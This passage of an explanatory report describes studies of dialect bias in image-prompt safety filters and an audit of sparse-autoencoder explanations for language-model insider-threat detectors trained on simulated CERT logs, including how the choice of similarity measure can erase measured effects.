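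NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier, LatentGuard compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts, and OpenAI's moderation service scores text for several kinds of harm. The first row of the table gives the share of standard English prompts that each filter flagged, and the other rows show the change in percentage points for each dialect.

| Dialect | NSFW-T, harmless prompts | LatentGuard, harmful prompts | OpenAI, harmful prompts |
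|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | +16.8 | +15.1 | −3.1 |
| Chicano | +28.2 | +7.9 | −1.9 |
| Singaporean | +5.7 | +4.7 | −1.5 |
| Indian | +0.1 | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Jamaican | −7.5 | +4.4 | −4.6 |

The most serious result is that NSFW-T flagged 44% of harmless prompts in Chicano English. Kim and colleagues also describe LatentGuard as over-flagging, but the prompts in that column are harmful, so a higher rate means better detection. OpenAI's service hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect. Its detection rate is low partly because of how "harmful" is defined, since more than a third of the "harmful" prompts involve logos, cartoon characters or politics, which the service may not be designed to catch.

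These differences are signed, unlike the call-centre flip rates, and the team tested them with McNemar's test. OpenAI's service flagged about 100 fewer harmful prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English, and variation between reruns can't easily explain that net drop.

### Typos at a matched distance

Perhaps the filters react to any unusual text. To test this, the team added random typos to the standard English prompts and adjusted their number until the typos changed each prompt as much as the dialect did. CLIP, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, supplied the measure of distance:

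1. The software computes how similar the standard and dialect versions of a prompt are according to CLIP.
2. It adds random typos to the standard version by replacing, deleting or swapping letters.
3. If the result is still too similar to the original, it tries a higher rate of typos. If the result is too different, it tries a lower rate.
4. It stops when the two similarities differ by no more than 0.005, or keeps the closest attempt.

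The team repeated this with five random seeds and averaged the filters' responses. Each seed produces different typos, so the five runs show how much the result depends on the choice of typos. Because the prompt changes between runs, they don't provide an instability floor.

The team then subtracted the effect of the typos from the effect of the dialect. The table gives both effects in percentage points for several cases.

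| Filter and prompts | Dialect | Effect of dialect | Effect of typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless | Chicano | +28.2 | −0.1 |
| NSFW-T, harmless | African American | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| LatentGuard, harmful | African American | +15.1 | −3.6 |
| LatentGuard, harmless | African American | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| OpenAI, harmful | Jamaican | −4.6 | −2.8 |

For NSFW-T, the typos had almost no effect, so distance from standard English, as CLIP measures it, doesn't explain the false alarms. The Jamaican English results support this, because those harmless prompts were also far from the originals, yet NSFW-T flagged fewer of them. In the last two rows, typos reproduced more than half of the effect, so the evidence for a reaction to dialect is weaker.

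Typos and dialect can still differ in other ways when their distance from the original prompt is matched. NSFW-T doesn't use CLIP, so two prompts that are equally far from the original according to CLIP may not be equally far from it for the filter. The changes can also be equal in size but differ in direction. The team found that dialect shifted CLIP's numbers in a slightly different direction from typos for all five dialects.

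The larger problem is that typos leave the tone of a prompt unchanged, while the dialect versions are often more casual. One harmless prompt describes a boy on a skateboard doing a "dynamic jump trick". The African American version has him "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", which raised NSFW-T's score from 0.05 to 0.92, while the version with typos scored 0.04. A Chicano version of a prompt about a train describes the lights as "all glowing and stuff", which many speakers of standard English might also say. NSFW-T may be reacting to slang or informality. A casual paraphrase in standard English, matched for distance in the same way, would test this.

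No native speakers checked the dialect prompts, but the team had another model translate them back into standard English, and an automatic judge found the same content in 98.5% of cases. This is good evidence that the dialect prompts described the same scenes, but translating slang back into standard English could remove the words that triggered the filter.

### From the filter to the picture

The team also tested two safeguards that act during image generation, starting the images in each pair from the same random noise, a form of coupled sampling. PromptGuard adds a safety instruction to the numerical form of the prompt. It moved the picture clearly away from a harmless request in 20% of cases with standard English and in 40–50% with the dialects. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image itself, did this in about 1% of cases or fewer. The measure is coarse because a change of style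 or layout can count as censorship, and the team did not repeat this test with typos.

### Retraining with dialect examples

Kim and colleagues then trained a new filter of the same type as NSFW-T. When they used only standard English examples, its false-alarm rate on dialect prompts differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When dialects made up 0.5% of the training data, the gap was 5.2 points, or 3.0 if training drew equally from every dialect. The gap was about 0.1 points with 1% dialect data, and it disappeared when all six varieties had equal shares.

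By these figures, about 40 dialect prompts among some 4,150 were enough, so the remedy would need little extra data. But the test was probably too easy. The harmless prompts are mostly lists of keywords and camera settings, which GPT-5.4 wrote from photo captions, while the harmful ones come from another collection and often use full sentences. A filter could separate them almost perfectly by style alone. Every dialect prompt in the test also came from the same translator as those in training. It is still unknown whether 40 examples would fix a filter that real people use.

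### What an error means for the person

If R1 grades a call on ten questions, about one answer would change on a rerun. Over hundreds of calls, these random errors mostly even out, but a bias against an employee's way of speaking does not. A single error can still be serious, because one of the audit's questions asks whether the employee disclosed a customer's private health or contact details, and a wrong "yes" could lead to an accusation of breaking the law.

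An employee who appeals a grade might ask the company to run the model again. With Haiku, the second grade would almost certainly match the first, which could look like confirmation even if the grade was wrong, so a person needs to read the transcript. If low grades lead to critical coaching notes, and the model's input for the next call includes those notes, one mistake could lower a series of grades.

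A person whose harmless image prompt triggers a filter gets no picture, or one that doesn't match the request, and may never learn why. Rewriting the prompt in standard English may solve the problem, but other users don't have to do that. When a filter misses a harmful prompt, the image mainly harms people who see it or appear in it.

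## Explaining insider-threat alerts

Some employers use software to look for insider threats, meaning employees who misuse their access, for instance by copying confidential files before they leave. The software scores how unusual each employee's day was, and an analyst reviews the highest scores. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) audits explanations of these alerts when the detector is a language model. BNY's monitors explained their ratings in words, but this detector produces only a score. Researchers therefore explain the score with internal features, which are patterns of neuron activity, and test those features by removing them inside the model.

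### Simulated employees

Employers rarely share records of real insiders, so most researchers use CERT, a set of simulated computer logs. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes the simulation. Each employee's behavior depends partly on fixed personality traits and on job satisfaction, which can change. The logs cover 500 days of logons, web visits, emails, file use and removable drives. A few employees also follow a script for misusing their access. In one script, an employee whose colleagues lose their jobs becomes dissatisfied, keeps less regular hours and uploads company documents to Dropbox.

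Angdembay used two releases of the CERT logs. Release 4.2 has 70 insiders among 1,000 employees, and release 6.2 has five among 4,000. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies that used CERT and found that nearly half relied on release 4.2, where insiders are so common that results often look better than they would in a real company.

Even on these data, most alerts are false. The detector in *Unsupervised User-Based Insider Threat Detection Using Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) flagged 860 of 966 malicious days and 22,960 normal ones, so fewer than 4% of its alerts were correct.

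### What the score measures

Angdembay's main detector is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on the days of employees who never misuse their access. Each day becomes a short text. The first lines are a profile, with the date, the employee's place in the organisation and their personality scores. The remaining lines describe behaviour, such as the number of sessions and what the employee did in each. The anomaly score is the average loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts each token from the tokens before it:

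s(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens scored, and the score is measured in nats. If a model gave every token a probability of 0.5, the score would be 0.69, and at 0.25 it would be 1.39. A day can score high because it is unusual for that employee, because the employee differs from those in the training data, or because some fields are hard to predict for anyone.

To separate these reasons, Angdembay scored the same predictions in three ways. The pooled AUROC is the chance that an incident day, meaning a day that belongs to an insider's script, scores higher than a normal day of any employee. The within-person AUROC compares an insider's incident days only with that insider's own normal days.

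| Tokens that count towards the score | Pooled AUROC | Within-person AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

The profile tokens are almost useless for finding incident days, and including them hides much of the signal in the behaviour tokens. Leaving them out improved the within-person ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders.

The pooled AUROC is a poor guide to whether a detector can find the right days for a given person, because 99.53% of the pairs it compares come from two different people. If a detector went from guessing to ranking each insider's own days perfectly, without changing how it ranked different people's days, its pooled AUROC would rise by only about 0.002. The 2022 detector divides each day's score by that person's average, which is meant to make scores comparable between people. This can improve the pooled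 ranking, but it can't change the order of one person's days.

The score still depends on who the employee is even when it covers only behaviour, because the model reads the profile before it predicts the behaviour. Angdembay replaced the profile in each insider's incident days with a non-insider's and left the behaviour unchanged. The loss on the behaviour tokens rose by 0.154 nats, so the typical probability of each token fell by about 14%. The swap made almost no difference in the same model before fine-tuning, so the detector learned this dependence from the CERT logs.

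This isn't necessarily a fault. A late logon may be routine for a system administrator but odd for an accountant. Some of the swaps also probably produced unlikely combinations, like the Danish customer with a Lebanese passport. In the simulation, personality influences behaviour, so a model trained on it should learn to use the personality scores. That influence could be weaker or stronger in a real company.

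### Splitting the model's activity into features

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that it passes to the next layer. In this detector the list has 4,096 numbers, called neurons here for simplicity. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few patterns, called internal features, from a large dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found a feature that was active mostly on apostrophes. Removing it lowered the next-token logit of "s", as in "let's", more than any other token's.

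Angdembay's SAE works on the difference between the hidden states of the fine-tuned model and the original one, since this is what the model learned from the logs. If q is that difference, after rescaling each neuron by its typical size, the SAE approximates it as

q ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₈₁₉₂d₈₁₉₂

Each d is a feature's fixed pattern, each z is how active the feature is at that token, and b is a constant. At most four of the 8,192 z values can be above zero. Training adjusts the patterns to make the approximation as close as possible.

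### Different comparisons, different features

Angdembay split the 70 insiders of release 4.2 into two groups of 35, one for choosing features and one for testing them. The explanation is the five features whose average activity on the first group's incident days most exceeded their activity in a reference group without insiders.

This comparison can select features that reflect who the insiders are rather than what they did. If many of the insiders were engineers and the reference group were mostly sales staff, a feature for engineering work could rank highest. For one of the five chosen features, a single insider accounted for 83% of the activity in the first group.

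The problem is worse in release 6.2, where one of the five insiders accounts for 45 of the 73 incident days. Angdembay repeatedly chose features using four insiders and tested them on the fifth. The original method's features were active on only 14 of the 73 days, all from two people. Angdembay also tried comparing insiders with their own normal days and giving each person equal weight. This replaced many of the features, and the new ones were active on 39 days across all five people. But one insider still accounted for 78–94% of the difference used to select the features, and for two of the five held-out insiders, the features were less active on incident days than on normal days. Five people are too few for any method of averaging to show what insiders have in common.

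Retraining the SAE can also change its features, even on the same model and data. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much removing each one raised a language model's loss. In five models, an average of 44 to 48 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained with a different seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The hidden states of these models vary mostly along one direction, and an SAE can rebuild that direction from many different sets of features. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, 73–99.5% of the top 50 had a close match across seeds.

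Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and removing features that nearly always reappeared did far more damage than removing four times as many that rarely reappeared. But they drew features at random from each group, whereas Delisle and Tan looked at the very top of the ranking. Across all features, Delisle and Tan also found that more important ones were slightly more likely to reappear. The instability therefore matters most for explanations that name only a few top features, like Angdembay's. Rescaling the neurons may reduce it, but the main results come from a single SAE, so it is unclear whether another SAE would lead to the same five features.

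### Removing five features

To remove the features, Angdembay set their activities to zero and subtracted their patterns from the hidden state, leaving everything else in place:

h′ = h − σ(z₁d₁ + … + z₅d₅)

Here h is the detector's hidden state, the sum covers the five chosen features, and σ restores each neuron's original scale. Angdembay then ran the rest of the model from h′ and measured the change in its loss on the behaviour tokens. This is feature ablation inside the model, but it removes all five features together, so it can't show which of them matters.

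The experiment used all 1,362 incident days in release 4.2, plus 380 normal days from the same insiders for comparison. The table gives results for the 35 insiders in the test group, in millinats (thousandths of a nat) per token.

| Comparison | Difference in loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Removal against no edit | +4.41 | 1.81 to 7.28 |
| Removal against a random edit of the same size | +5.53 | 2.89 to 8.63 |
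| Removal against removing five other active features | +4.28 | 1.71 to 7.18 |
| Incident days against matched normal days | −4.60 | −9.43 to −0.62 |

The first three rows show that the detector uses these features to predict behaviour. The effect is small, since 4.41 millinats lowers a token's typical probability by less than half a percent. Swapping the profile had an effect about 35 times as large.

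The last row shows the difference in effect between removing the five features and removing five others, on incident days compared with normal days. If the features represented misuse, removing them should have had more effect on incident days, but it had less. They may represent something common in everyday work that happened to be more frequent among the insiders.

Angdembay replaced the feature activities on an insider's day with activities from donors. Averaged over all suitable donors, activities from harmless employees raised the model's loss more than those from other insiders' incident days did. An earlier analysis had seemed to show that the features captured something harmful, because a harmless employee's activities appeared to "repair" the model's predictions, but that result came from the best of many donors.

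The controls in the table also have faults. The five other features were mostly active in different parts of the text, so only 68 of the 7,394 tokens where Angdembay removed them were among the 15,775 where the chosen features were active. The random edits kept most of the chosen features' activity overall but strengthened it at thousands of tokens. A better control would change the same tokens in nearly the same way as removing the chosen features does, but leave those features unchanged.

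### Which edit is most similar?

Such a control serves the same purpose as a paraphrase in a test of gender swaps. Angdembay considered only edits that keep the five features at their original readings, give the other active features the values they have after the removal, and are no larger than the removal. Among these, Angdembay searched for the edit closest to the removal. The measured effect, θ, is the rise in loss after the removal minus the rise after the control.

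To find the closest edit, the auditor must decide how much a change in each neuron counts. One standard measure counts changes in all neurons equally, and another counts each neuron's change relative to its typical size. An invented example with two neurons shows why the choice matters. Removing a feature lowers neuron A by 4 and neuron B by 2, which raises the loss by 3. The feature's reading is the sum of the two neurons, so the control may change A and B only by equal and opposite amounts. Each unit taken from A raises the loss by 1, and each unit added to B raises it by 0.5.

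| How changes count | Closest control (A, B) | Rise in loss after control | Measured effect θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | −1, +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B three times as much as A | +0.5, −0.5 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| A twice as much as B | −2, +2 | 3 | 0 |

The removal is identical in every row, but the auditor could report a large effect, a smaller one or none, depending on which of the three measures they use, and none of the measures is obviously wrong.

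### The tipping radius

Angdembay's tipping radius is a linear estimate of the smallest change to the similarity measure that would make the effect disappear. A small radius means the result depends heavily on the auditor's choice of measure.

Suppose that one measure gives neuron j the weight wⱼ and another gives it the weight w′ⱼ. The distance between the two measures is

distance = largest log(w′ⱼ/wⱼ) − smallest log(w′ⱼ/wⱼ)

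A distance of log 2, or 0.69, means that the measures disagree by at most a factor of two about how much one neuron counts relative to another. Now let cⱼ be the rate at which θ changes as the logarithm of neuron j's weight increases. The tipping radius is

r* = 2|θ| / Σ|cⱼ|

In the example with equal weights, θ is 1.5 and the two rates are −2.25 and 2.25, which gives an estimated radius of 3/4.5, or 0.67. This is close to the actual distance at which the effect disappears, 0.69, where A counts twice as much as B. Angdembay reports the radius as a share of the distance between the two standard measures. If the first two rows of the table were the standard measures, that distance would be log 3, or 1.10, and the radius would be 61% of it.

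With thousands of neurons, the radius can be much smaller, because each weight needs to move only slightly in the direction that reduces the effect, and the small reductions add up. But an auditor has to know how each weight affects the result to find those directions.

### Rebuilding the controls

Because the radius is only an estimate, Angdembay tested it with native reruns, which rebuild every control under the changed measure and run the model again. For comparison, Angdembay changed the weights by the same distance in random directions. The tests covered 34 runs of seven language models, and Angdembay fixed the predictions and the rules for judging them before 32 of those runs. The runs included insider-threat detectors, as well as ordinary models reading CERT days, web pages or real security logs. The table gives five examples, starting from the measure that counts all neurons equally.

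| Model and text | Effect (millinats) | Radius, share of distance between standard measures | Effect left after worst-case change | Largest shift from random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B detector, CERT | 4.02 | 2.0% | −36% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 3B detector, CERT | 0.51 | 5.9% | 3% | 7.4% |
| GPT-2, web pages | 1.37 | 17.6% | −7% | 9.6% |
| Llama 1B, security logs | 1.31 | 1.8% | 0% | 3.7% |
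| Gemma 1B detector, CERT | −0.10 | 74% | 96% | 18.6% |

A negative figure in the fourth column means the effect changed sign. In 33 of the 34 runs, the radius was at most 18% of the distance between the two standard measures, and moving that far in the worst direction removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. The exception was the Gemma detector, whose effect was already close to zero.

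Random changes of the same size shifted the effect by at most 11%, apart from five runs of detectors with small or uncertain effects, where the shift reached 27.5%. In a random change, some weights move in the harmful direction and others in the opposite one, so their influences mostly cancel. The typical shift is about

|θ| / √n

where n is the number of neurons over which the sensitivity effectively spreads. In the language models that Angdembay checked, n was between 199 and 1,804, so a typical random change shifted the effect by only 2–7%. An auditor who tried a few random measures would wrongly conclude that the choice hardly matters. Switching from one standard measure to the other would also look reassuring, because it never changed the sign of a clear effect, although it changed the size by up to 46% in most runs and by a factor of 2.4 in one.

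These results show that someone who has already seen an audit's result could make it disappear by choosing a measure that looks reasonable. Angdembay therefore recommends that auditors choose the measure in advance and publish the tipping radius with the effect. The results don't mean that an honest audit with a standard measure will usually go wrong, because nobody is likely to choose the worst measure by accident.

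The 18% figure also makes some of the changes sound smaller than they are. For the main detector, the two standard measures disagree by a factor of about 20,000 over the relative weight of some neurons, so even a small share of that distance can be a noticeable change. Across the 33 runs, the worst-case measure changed relative weights by factors of up to 1.06 in the mildest case and 6.54 in the most extreme. Angdembay also tried a distance that adds up the changes to all the weights instead of using only the most extreme ones. On that scale, the worst-case measure was between 6.5% and 141% of the way from one standard measure to the other. The tipping radius therefore also depends on how distance is measured.

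### Why more runs don't reduce it

This sensitivity does not come from variation between runs. The detector scores a fixed text and samples no tokens, so a rerun with the same control gives the same loss, apart from rounding. Rounding did spoil one test, in which Angdembay was trying to predict changes as small as 0.03 millinats in a Pythia model, but more precise arithmetic fixed the problem.

Adding more documents doesn't help either, because it reduces the uncertainty about θ under one measure, but a different measure has a different θ. On the real security logs, the effects were between 24 and 112 standard errors from zero, and the worst-case measure still removed nearly all of them. Choosing between deleting a customer's nationality and swapping it raises the same problem.

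Other tests of a model's internal parts have similar problems. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that a component's measured effect varies widely between inputs, and that small changes to the data or settings can lead researchers to identify very different sets of components as responsible for a behaviour.

### Few insiders and small effects

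Most of the evidence about the tipping radius comes from ordinary language models rather than insider-threat detectors. Angdembay tested each run from both standard measures. Allowing for sampling error, the worst-case change clearly removed at least 80% of the effect in 50 of 52 tests on ordinary models, but in only 2 of 16 tests on detectors. Both of those detector tests were on the main detector, whose run was exploratory.

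The detectors' effects were often too small to measure. When Angdembay retrained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen detector with three new seeds, one new version reproduced the original result, and the other two had too few days with a measurable effect for the main test. For a Llama detector, the software could build suitable controls for only 3 of 600 days. These results neither confirm nor contradict the main finding. They also mean nobody could run this test for many alerts, so an employee might receive an explanation that no one can check.

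The simulated data limit the rest of the audit. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that CERT lacks Slack conversations and other records typical of a modern office, and omits forms of misuse such as social engineering, where someone tricks a colleague into giving them access. The real security logs, one set from a competition with 24 participants and the other from a laboratory's logon records, don't fill this gap. Angdembay used them only to test the control's measure and the radius, not whether the features reveal misuse.

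Glasser and Lindauer chose most of the simulation's settings without data from real employees, and they warn that it can't confirm theories about how malicious people behave. Even a feature that was active on every incident day and on no other day would show only that the detector had learned to recognise the simulation's scripts. An incident day also contains ordinary work, and the model has no data on why anyone did anything. The score, the named features and the effect of removing them would therefore not support an analyst who told an employee that the software had found signs of malicious intent.
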